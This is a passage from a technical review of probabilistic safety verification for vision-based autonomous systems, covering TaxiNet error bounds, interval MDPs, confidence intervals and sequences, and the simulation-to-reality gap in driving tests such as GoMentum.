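The paper illustrates the check with a system that has two ordinary states. One segment leads to an error with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. φ contains every distribution that gives neither state a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution gives the first state a probability of 0.7, so ε must be at least 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper's value of 0.15 is too low. After a segment without an error, neither state's probability exceeds about 0.63, so the distribution is still in φ and the bound applies to any number of segments.

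For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark segments, the researchers use ε = 0.306. The risk is then at most 0.52 for two segments, 0.84 for five and 0.97 for ten. The figure for two is lower than the 0.551 in the table because φ excludes some of the starts that the table allows. In bright light alone, ε can be as low as 0.01 if the start is good enough, and the risk over ten segments is then at most 0.096.

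The bound is valid but not tight, since it assumes the worst rate for every segment. It is most useful for deciding which conditions to exclude. In a second case study, on a model racing car, the conditions are the types of track. The smallest workable ε was 0.74 with left turns and 0.13 without them. Watson and colleagues advise taking all these probabilities "with a grain of salt", because their models of the aircraft and the car are so coarse.

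### Errors that persist

The Markov chains assume that each error is independent of the one before, given the true state and the light. This is doubtful because successive pictures of the same taxiway are nearly identical. In the three-band model, an aircraft in the centre makes a needless right turn with probability 0.29. It then has to turn left, and fails to do so with probability 0.26. If the errors are independent, the two occur in succession with probability 0.076. If a shadow on the taxiway caused the first error and always caused the second, the probability of both would be 0.29.

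The guard inside the network depends on the same assumption. When a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row (ten in the published code). If each picture independently has a 17.9% chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very low probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well. But if darkness makes one picture fail, the next nine, taken moments later, will probably fail too.

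The weakest assumption avoids this problem because it lists safe sequences of estimates and contains no probabilities. Persistent errors affect how often the monitor stops the aircraft, but not whether the guarantee holds. The order of errors doesn't matter for contracts either, provided every estimate conforms. It does matter when testing conformance, because 15,000 consecutive video frames contain much less information than 15,000 independent pictures.

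Hidden conditions also affect the two approaches differently. Watson and colleagues could separate bright from dark pictures because someone had identified light as a relevant condition. If the dark set mixes wet and dry taxiways, its error rates may be as misleading for a wet taxiway as the pooled error rates were for a dark one. Contracts have a similar limitation, since engineers test conformance only over the conditions they vary. However, an assumption about the estimates can cover wet taxiways without being specific to them, as long as water affects only the picture. If the aircraft also skids, the model of its movement is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

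Even with the right conditions, the test pictures have to resemble those in service. For their measured model, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how well such a model carries over to a new environment. They give each error probability a range instead of a single value and prove that Φ holds with probability at least 1 − β for all values in those ranges. They then record runs in the new environment and calculate the confidence, 1 − γ, that its error probabilities also lie within the ranges. The guarantee for the new environment is then that, with confidence 1 − γ, Φ holds with probability at least 1 − β. An airport operator could use this method before introducing the system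 on a new taxiway. However, it requires recordings that include the aircraft's true position, so it cannot warn of a condition that first appears in service.

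## How does uncertainty in a model learned from data enter the guarantee?

Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error probabilities by counting its mistakes on test images. A second set of images from the same camera would have given slightly different estimates. If a verifier treats one set of estimates as exact, its result is correct for those estimates but may not be correct for any real system.

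Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, compares MDPs that treat the observed distribution as if it were the true one with robust MDPs, which allow for every distribution within a certain distance of the observed one. The value calculated from a robust MDP bounds the controller's true performance with high probability, even when samples are limited. The non-robust MDPs lack some of the guarantees that robust MDPs provide.

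### Three misses in a hundred

Suppose a detector misses 3 of 100 test pedestrians, so that the estimated probability of a miss is 3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the true probability p. For k misses in n independent trials and a permitted error δ:

- the lower end is the p at which k or more misses have probability δ/2;
- the upper end is the p at which k or fewer misses have probability δ/2.

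With k = 3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Intervals constructed this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever its value. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends this method for verification partly because of that guarantee, since several popular formulas reach the stated confidence only on average or fail for small samples.

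Now suppose that the car crashes only if the detector misses a pedestrian in three successive pictures. The probability of that depends on p and on whether the misses are connected:

| Probability of one miss | Three in a row, independent | Three in a row, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (estimate) | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 33 |
| 8.5% (upper end) | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 12 |

If the misses are independent, moving from the estimate of 3% to the upper end of the interval makes a crash 23 times as likely, because the calculation cubes p. Correlation between misses has a far larger effect, raising the risk at the 3% estimate by a factor of about 1,100. The interval does not account for correlation because it covers only the probability of a single miss.

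The interval is also valid only if the trials are independent. If the pictures came from about 33 short clips, each with three nearly identical pictures, the three misses might all come from one clip and so count as one miss in 33 trials. The upper end of the interval would then be about 16% instead of 8.5%.

An estimate of zero is especially risky. If the detector misses nobody in 100 trials and the modeller enters a miss probability of 0, the transition for a miss disappears from the model, and the verifier can prove that a miss never happens. The Clopper–Pearson interval for those trials still includes probabilities up to 3.6%.

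When a property has no deadline, the guarantee can depend on whether a transition is impossible or just rare, and more data cannot settle that. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has so far only come up tails. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and no finite number of tails can show which is the case. Modellers therefore have to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

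### Letting an adversary choose the probabilities

For every state s, action a and successor s′, an interval MDP has a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the transition probability. It permits every distribution μ that satisfies

ℓ(s, a, s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for all s′, with Σ μ(s′) = 1.

Each step now has three parts: an action is chosen, an adversary (called "nature" in the literature) picks one of the permitted distributions, and the successor state is drawn from that distribution.

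In a convex MDP, the set of permitted distributions can have any shape, such as an ellipsoid, as long as it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Such a set can fit the data more closely than intervals, which also permit combinations of values that are plausible individually but unlikely to occur together.

Robust value iteration calculates V(s), the probability of staying safe that a controller can secure from state s against the worst permitted distributions. It goes through the states again and again and updates each value by

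V(s) ← max over actions a of [ min over permitted μ of Σ μ(s′) V(s′) ].

To see one update, suppose the detector found 92 of the 100 pedestrians in time, found 5 late and missed 3. The current values V(s′) are invented for this example.

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Current V(s′) | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in time | 0.92 | 0.848–0.965 | 1.0 | 0.848 |
| Found late | 0.05 | 0.016–0.113 | 0.9 | 0.067 |
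| Missed | 0.03 | 0.006–0.085 | 0.5 | 0.085 |

The adversary first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.870 of the probability. It then spends the remaining 0.130 on the worst outcomes first. Raising "missed" to its upper bound takes 0.079, and the last 0.051 goes to "found late". The value of driving on is therefore

0.848 × 1.0 + 0.067 × 0.9 + 0.085 × 0.5 = 0.951,

whereas the estimates give 0.980. Suppose the controller could slow down instead, with a value of 0.96. A controller that trusted the estimates would drive on, but the robust one slows down, and V(s) becomes 0.96. The algorithm repeats such updates until the values hardly change.

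Each of these three intervals has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three are right may be as low as 85%. For 95% overall, each interval may have at most a 0.05/3 probability of being wrong, which makes it wider. In larger models, δ is split among all the unknown probabilities in the same way.

### The cost of computing the worst case

The adversary can choose from infinitely many distributions, but it only needs the extreme ones. Before 2013, the best known method turned an interval MDP into an ordinary MDP that listed all the extreme distributions, of which there can be exponentially many. This method showed that the problem is in co-NP, a class that includes problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

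In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) avoid the list by replacing the adversary's minimisation or maximisation with its dual, an equivalent problem that adds only a moderate number of variables and constraints. For intervals, the whole task then becomes a single linear program. PCTL is a temporal logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.9", and verifying a PCTL formula this way takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. If the property has a deadline, such as "within 100 steps", the time also grows in proportion to the deadline. The result also covers a wide class of convex MDPs, which members of the group later used to model human drivers.

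The result requires that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, a condition called rectangularity. This condition keeps the computation manageable but can be unrealistic. For instance, if the same unknown fog density affects every state, the adversary may still choose thick fog in one state and clear air in the next.

Puggelli and colleagues solve a problem in which an adversary chooses both the actions and the probabilities to work against the property. Designing a controller that chooses actions well while the adversary chooses the probabilities is a game between two sides, and is harder. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this game for controllers that collect rewards, where later rewards count for less. Evaluating a given controller takes polynomial time. But a polynomial-time algorithm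 for deciding whether any controller reaches a required value would also solve parity games in polynomial time, a long-standing open problem when Pérez wrote.

Small uncertainties can change a result greatly. In one of Puggelli and colleagues' case studies, several computers toss virtual coins to reach a common decision. Increasing one protocol setting makes agreement more likely when the coins are fair, but if one computer's coin may deviate from fairness by just 1%, increasing it soon makes agreement less likely in the worst case. In their other case study, a device must find a free network address before a deadline. Uncertainty about lost messages and the choice of address raised the worst-case probability of failure to as much as 15 times its value with exact probabilities.

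### From test data to a nested guarantee

Peper and colleagues build an interval MDP to carry a guarantee over to a new environment. They know the controller and the laws of motion but not how the perception system's estimates err. They divide the possible states into small tiles and then proceed in three steps.

To build the abstraction, the method places the system in each tile, records many estimates and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate. An algorithm then works out which tiles the system can reach after each estimate. If it can reach several, the adversary chooses among them. The resulting interval MDP should contain the real system with confidence 1 − α.

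A model checker finds the adversary's worst choices and returns 1 − β, a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies Φ.

The validation step uses new runs recorded in another environment, E′. For each tile, it starts from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as having already seen every possible estimate once, and adds the new counts. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over the error rates that the system might have in E′. The tile's conformance is the share of random samples from the posterior that lie inside the tile's intervals.

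The guarantee for the original environment is that, with confidence 1 − α, the system satisfies Φ with probability at least 1 − β. For the new environment E′, the confidence is instead 1 − γ, which is the posterior probability that the interval MDP covers the system in E′.

The guarantee is nested because β describes chance events in future runs, while γ describes ignorance about which system the engineers have. With 1 − γ = 0.9 and 1 − β = 0.95, the next run succeeds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. But all the runs share the 10% risk that the model does not apply, in which case the guarantee covers none of them and every run might fail.

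Engineers who choose a smaller α get wider intervals. The model is then more likely to cover the system in E′, but the adversary also has more freedom, which lowers the safety bound.

### A waypoint and a mountain car

In the first test, a simulated agent has to get within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers just beyond it. The agent knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each. With α = 0.05, the verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the most distant start to 0.84 for a start near the goal.

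In simulations without any change to the environment, the agent succeeded every time. The bound is therefore correct but cautious, partly because only about a fifth of the model's transitions from a typical state also occurred in the real system. In a separate test, the bound rose as the tiles got smaller, from 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide to 0.695 at 0.75 units and 0.9998 at 0.5 units. The main test also used 0.5-unit tiles, and the paper does not explain why its results were so much lower.

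To test validation, the researchers created ten altered environments by adding a constant error to the estimates, and compared them with four fresh data sets from the original environment. The score for 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78 for the original environment and 0 for all the altered ones. However, even the mildest alteration cut the success rate to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller alterations because they could not tell whether the model should still cover them. An operator would probably notice half of all runs failing even without a statistical test, so validation would be most useful for the smaller alterations that were left out.

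The second test is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 estimates for each. For two starting states, the verified probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991. In both, the car starts high on the slope, moving fast towards the goal, and could reach it in about four steps. The published figures therefore do not cover the difficult part of the task. The researchers validated this model only on new data with the same amount of noise. They name scalability as their main limitation, especially for systems with non-linear motion such as this one.

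### Gaps between the theorem and the procedure

The guarantee for E′ requires the whole system to lie inside the interval MDP, so the error rates of all the tiles it can reach must lie inside their intervals at once. The published conformance scores are medians over the tiles, and a median of 0.78 is possible even if nearly half the tiles score 0. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some tiles score badly only because they receive little data. The median works well for telling environments apart, but it is not the 1 − γ in the theorem.

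They call the minimum over all tiles the conservative alternative, but it is not sufficient either. Each tile has its own posterior, so the probability that all of them conform is the product of their scores. If each of 576 tiles scored 0.99, that product would be 0.3%. For the product to reach 90%, each tile would need a score of about 0.9998.

The first step has a similar problem, because the algorithm splits α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With α = 0.05, the expected number of tiles whose true error rates lie outside their intervals could be as many as 29 of the 576, although the actual number is probably lower because Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative. Splitting α among the tiles as well would fix this, but for the mountain car, which has 11 possible estimates per tile, keeping the intervals equally narrow would take roughly twice as much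 data.

Two details of the published algorithms could also leave real behaviour out of the model. They calculate intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data, and an error with a true probability of 1% has a 13% chance of never occurring in 200 samples. They also work out where the system can go by testing only the corners of each tile. The mountain car's controller chooses among three actions, and a position in the middle of a tile may trigger an action that no corner triggers. However, the model covered every trajectory the researchers sampled in their simulations.

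Like the Markov chains for TaxiNet, the method assumes independent samples and errors that depend only on the current state, so it does not account for errors that persist throughout a run, such as those caused by a dirty lens. The uniform prior has a strong influence when data are scarce. In the paper's example, a tile has 28 observations spread over four of the 11 possible estimates, and the posterior still assigns the seven unobserved estimates a combined probability of 18% on average.

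### Collecting data until the answer looks good

Kueffner and colleagues show that the usual guarantee becomes invalid if engineers keep collecting data and recalculating their intervals until the result is precise enough. A 95% interval is right 95% of the time for a number of samples fixed in advance. Checking after 100 samples and again after 200 gives two chances of error. They prove that for standard intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, someone who keeps checking forever can be certain of eventually getting an interval that excludes the true value. They find this mistake in six of seven earlier works on verifying MDPs from samples, and conclude that it invalidates the correctness proofs in those works.

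Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One version compares a candidate value q with a forecast that learns from the data as they arrive:

M(q) = (probability that the forecasts gave to the observed data) / (probability of the data if q were the true value).

If q is the true value, the probability that M(q) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, engineers can therefore discard q as soon as M(q) reaches 20, and the values not yet discarded form the interval at any moment. For 3 misses in 100, starting from a uniform forecast, the interval is about 0.2% to 13%, compared with 0.6% to 8.5% for Clopper–Pearson. It is wider, but it lets engineers look at the data whenever they like and stop at any time.

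This need not add to the total work of verification. Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed, on average, a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. Part of the reduction comes from updating the estimates after every sample, which lets the tool direct its simulations to the states that matter most.

### How the need for data grows

A simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how the number of samples depends on the size of the model. To estimate K probabilities to within ±c, all correct together with confidence 1 − δ, each state and action needs about

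n = ln(2K/δ) / (2c²)

samples. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, n is about 18,000 for a single probability and 64,000 for each of 10,000 probabilities. Splitting the permitted error among more probabilities is therefore fairly cheap. The real cost is that every state needs its own samples, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The waypoint model has two variables with 24 tiles each, and its 576 tiles took 115,200 estimates. A third variable of the same kind would bring this to 2.8 million, and a fourth to 66 million.

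Data from ordinary operation also leave gaps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has mostly driven along the main corridor and then considers a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. In an interval MDP, a transition without data gets the interval [0, 1], so the adversary can choose the worst-case probability and the verifier will not certify the route.

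Some probabilities do not need to be estimated. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if a controller can stay within a group of states indefinitely and reach each state from every other, the exact probabilities within the group do not affect whether it can eventually reach a goal. Skipping these estimates and using better intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

Assuming that states share structure gives larger reductions in the number of samples needed. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bound for MDPs whose transitions depend linearly on d features. For runs of H steps and a permitted error ε in the result, the number of samples grows roughly as d³H⁴/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reports much more efficient learning for models that divide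 the state into components.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, let many transitions share a few unknown parameters. In one example, a controller on Earth communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are the same everywhere. An interval [l, u] measured at one position then restricts θ₁ and θ₂ through

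l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u,

and so narrows the intervals at all the other positions too, including those the rover has never visited.

For the smallest version of this task, using separate intervals from 100,000 simulated journeys bounded the best policy's probability of success only between 0 and 0.80. Using shared parameters with the same data narrowed the range to between 0.49 and 0.52. Calculating the exact worst case for shared parameters is NP-hard in general because the adversary's choices are no longer independent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use slightly larger sets of distributions that are easier to handle and still contain the true one.

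The narrower range is valid only if the formula is right. If no values of θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy all the measured intervals, the modeller has evidence that the formula is wrong, because with a correct formula this happens with probability at most δ. But the check can miss an error at positions with few measurements, where the intervals are wide enough to fit almost any formula. For example, if hills block one of the channels in a valley that the rover has never entered, the model will still give a narrow interval there, calculated from measurements on open ground.

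## Do results from a simulator hold in the real world?

Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the Mars rover's 100,000 journeys, and Peper and colleagues simulated their waypoint and mountain-car runs. More simulated runs reduce uncertainty about how the simulator behaves, but not about whether a real rover would behave the same way. Engineers call the difference between a simulator's predictions and the behaviour of the system it models the simulation gap.

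Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two errors that the gap can cause. If a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, the simulator has created false confidence, which can put a dangerous system on the road. If the system fails only in simulation, the simulator has raised a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time. The weeding robot's simulator made both errors, since it did not reproduce the skid at the edge of the field and it let the robot go impossibly fast downhill.

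A single accuracy figure can hide missed failures, which are more serious than false alarms. If a car fails 2% of its physical tests, a simulator that predicts a pass on every test is 98% accurate but misses every failure.

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in a simulator and at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They drove around the site recording hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data, then used it to build a digital twin, a virtual copy that included the bumps and cracks in the road. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and the simulated car also ran Apollo.

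In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. Three parameters vary:

- the pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car;
- they walk 4 to 7 metres before stopping;
- they hesitate for 1 to 3 seconds.

The safety requirement was G(distance > 2.5 m), measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so at that limit the centre of a pedestrian in front of the car is only about 40 centimetres from the bumper, and the actual gap is smaller by half the thickness of their body.

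Fremont and colleagues described the scenario in Scenic and used VerifAI to draw 1,294 cases, of which about 2% violated the requirement. They plotted the results and picked seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but lay close to failures in the plot (M), and two had only safe cases around them (S). On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform.

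| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run (range) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

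Of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. These are percentages of runs, and the 23 runs cover only seven cases.

### How far 23 runs can carry

If the runs were independent, the Clopper–Pearson intervals would be 24% to 91% for the first percentage and 68% to 99.8% for the second. The simulator's result does seem to help predict the track result. If the two were unrelated, a split at least this favourable to the simulator would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But repeated runs of the same case are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests.

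The percentages also don't describe all 1,294 cases, because the researchers chose the seven for contrast and left out a group of failures with long starting delays, which were hard to reproduce with the track equipment. The choice matters because passing cases far outnumbered failing ones. If the track rates held for all 1,294 cases and each had one run, the 26 or so failing cases would produce about 16 unsafe runs and the passing cases about 85. More than four in five failures on the track would then come from cases that the simulator had passed. The true share is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs of passing cases used marginal ones. But the five runs of S1 and S2, though all safe, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52% for such cases.

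Requiring a larger margin in simulation can be a poor way to avoid false confidence, as case M3 shows. Its simulated distance was 5.85 metres, more than twice the limit, yet one track run came within 1.94 metres. A threshold high enough to reject M3 would also have rejected every other case except S2. M3's position among simulated failures was a better warning than its margin, but only one of the ten marginal runs was unsafe, which is too few to establish a rule.

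Some of the variation came from the track. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such errors from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the parameters that had actually occurred on the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths and treats one metre of displacement as equal to one second of delay. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on this scale, and from one another by 1 to 4.

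If the bound on this distance were small enough, a temporal-logic guarantee would carry over from the simulator to the track. But if a deviation of 5 were entirely in position, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres in reality, and it came closer than 7.5 metres in all seven cases. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not yet accurate enough for guarantees about the real car.

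They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They diagnosed only the track runs, so even when a test was unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the simulated car may have failed for a different reason.

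### Four ways to test a small car

A later experiment isolates the causes better, at the price of a much smaller vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small-scale car on indoor tracks, with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor. They compared four kinds of test:

- software-in-the-loop, in which the car, its sensors and the track are all simulated;
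- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which the real car drives but its software receives simulated sensor data;
- mixed reality, in which the real car drives with its real sensors, and a program adds virtual objects to their data;
- a fully physical test.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, trained on nearly 180,000 samples based on real laps. The other was modular, with separate programs for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it. On an easy course, with obstacles on straight stretches, neither system failed in any kind of test. A harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room.

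| System and course | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulator raised false alarms about the camera network in one room and missed real failures in a new room, so no fixed safety margin could correct both errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to simulated images that differed too much from the network's training data. They think the simulator missed the failures because its visuals stayed the same and didn't include the new room's unfamiliar background, which caused the network's errors in reality.

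For the lidar system, they could test the explanation directly by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The planner then completed all eight physical runs and all eight simulated ones, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. So the failures came from perception, and they had not shown up in the simulator because its sensor data were too clean.

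The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for a given throttle setting, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Putting the real car in the loop removed nearly all of these motion errors. The camera network still failed all five runs on the harder course, so correcting the largest measurable error may not correct the verdict.

Mixed reality gave the same failure counts as the physical tests throughout. This is partly to be expected, because most of each image came from the real camera in the real room. The method can vary only what the program adds to the image, and it still needs the car and the room. The counts are also too small to show that the underlying failure rates are equal, since 4 failures in 8 tests is compatible with rates from 16% to 84%. The researchers note that the small car and their less than photorealistic simulator may have made the gap between simulated and physical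 results larger than it would be in industry, though they expect similar problems there.

### What researchers measure and what companies need

The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap, chosen from 4,195 publications. It sorts their quantitative comparisons into four main families:

| What the study compares | Number of studies |
|---|---|
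| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Behaviour or path of the driving system | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use measures from more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Most studies therefore cannot trace a discrepancy from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the verdict. Even a study that measures all four may not have tested whether a discrepancy at one stage causes a discrepancy at the next. A more realistic image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment. The mapping recommends that researchers report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, so that readers can see the rates of false passes and false failures.

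The mapping covers published research, which may differ from practice in industry. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries. The researchers already had contacts with seven of them, so the interviews show problems that occur in companies but not how common they are.

These experts judged a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception or hardware timing. They also noted that the simulated system can differ from the real one. Engineers often compress a neural network to fit on the car's computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the original. A simulation that uses the original network therefore verifies a different S, no matter how accurate E is.

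One tester described critical car failures that appear only occasionally and that nobody can reproduce under the same conditions, which makes them hard to compare with a simulation. Song and colleagues found concrete techniques for making simulators more realistic and collecting more scenarios, but no generally effective way to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

### Correcting an average with paired tests

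A biased simulator can still help to estimate how often a car fails. Among the methods that the mapping describes is Sim2Val, which uses paired tests and a statistical technique called control variates. Engineers run n scenarios both physically and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The estimate of the real failure rate is then

ȳ − b (z̄ − Z̄),

where ȳ is the physical failure rate in the paired tests, z̄ is the simulated rate in the same tests, Z̄ is the simulated rate over the large set, and b is a weight that reflects how closely the two results move together.

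In an invented example, a car fails 6% of 100 physical tests, 4% of the same tests in simulation, and 2% of 100,000 further simulations. The 100 tests evidently included more than their share of difficult scenarios. With b = 0.6, the estimate falls by 0.6 × (4% − 2%), from 6% to 4.8%. The simulator's failure rate can be wrong without biasing the estimate, because the same bias affects both simulated rates, z̄ and Z̄, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

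The gain depends on the correlation ρ between physical and simulated results. With unlimited simulation and the best b, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The GoMentum runs give a correlation of about 0.6, so 100 paired tests would give an estimate about as precise as 158 physical tests alone. That is probably optimistic, because the researchers had picked cases with clear verdicts. With a correlation of 0.95, 100 pairs would be about as precise as 1,000 physical tests.

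The paired scenarios also have to be a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive, so engineers cannot reuse cases found by searching for failures. The result is an average failure rate, which does not show how things can go wrong in a particular state.

### Bounding the gap in every state

A proof requires a limit on the gap in every state that the system can reach. A simulation gap function supplies one for a single time step. Let f(x, u) be the next state according to a simple mathematical model, when the current state is x and the controller's command is u. Let f̂(x, u) be the next state of the reference system. The gap function γ(x, u) has to satisfy

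| f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u) | ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every x and u and each component i of the state, such as a position or an angle. An earlier approach used one number for the whole system. A function can be large where the model is poor and small elsewhere, so it forces less caution on the controller.

Nobody can test every state, so the method assumes Lipschitz continuity to cover the states in between. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. If engineers know L, they can use the gap measured in one state to bound the gap in nearby states.

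In an invented example, a cart moves along a line towards a wall at the 3-metre mark. The model predicts a next position of x + 0.5u, where x is the current position in metres, u is the commanded velocity, between −1 and 1 m/s, and each step lasts half a second.

1. Engineers test the cart every 2 centimetres, so no position is more than 1 centimetre from a tested one.
2. At the tested positions near the wall, the reference cart ends up at most 3 centimetres from the prediction, whatever the command.
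3. The gap has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so it can grow by at most 2 × 1 = 2 centimetres between a tested position and an untested one.
4. The gap is therefore at most 3 + 2 = 5 centimetres at every position near the wall.

With the cart at 2.70 metres, a controller that relies on the model alone may choose any speed up to 0.6 m/s, because 2.70 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.00. At that speed the reference cart could overshoot by 5 centimetres and hit the wall. A controller that allows for the gap requires 2.70 + 0.5u + 0.05 ≤ 3, which limits the speed to 0.5 m/s. It must also check that every position the cart might reach has a safe next command. Every position does in this case, because the cart can reverse.

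In general, such a controller treats the next state as any point in

f(x, u) + [ −γ(x, u), γ(x, u) ],

and picks a command only if all these points are acceptable. This is an over-approximation of the reference system, provided that γ is correct. The controller measures the state again at each step, so the errors do not pile up. If it drove the cart for ten steps without looking, they could add up to half a metre. The method therefore assumes accurate measurements of the state, and a camera that misjudges positions needs its own allowance.

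### A neural network as the bound

The engineers still have to choose a form for γ. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), Sangeerth and Jagtap use a neural network, which can follow a complicated gap more closely than a formula fixed in advance. They train it to be at least as large as the gap at every sample and otherwise as small as possible. Because the network's output also varies between samples, the bound for unseen states needs an extra term:

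γ(x, u) = network(x, u) + L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + L₂ₓεₓ + L₂ᵤεᵤ.

Here εₓ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample, and εᵤ is the same for commands. L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L₂ₓ and L₂ᵤ are those of the gap.

One test of the method used a wheeled robot that can move in any direction within a 3-by-3-metre square. In the simple model, the robot moves exactly at the commanded speed. The reference was Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. A controller designed for the simple model drove the Gazebo robot into an obstacle, while a controller designed with the gap function reached the target without hitting anything. A similar test on a pendulum also succeeded.

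The numbers show what the extension to unseen states costs. With εₓ = 0.01, εᵤ = 0.014, L₁ = 10 and the other two constants close to 1, the added terms are

0.172 + 0.010 + 0.014 ≈ 0.20 metres.

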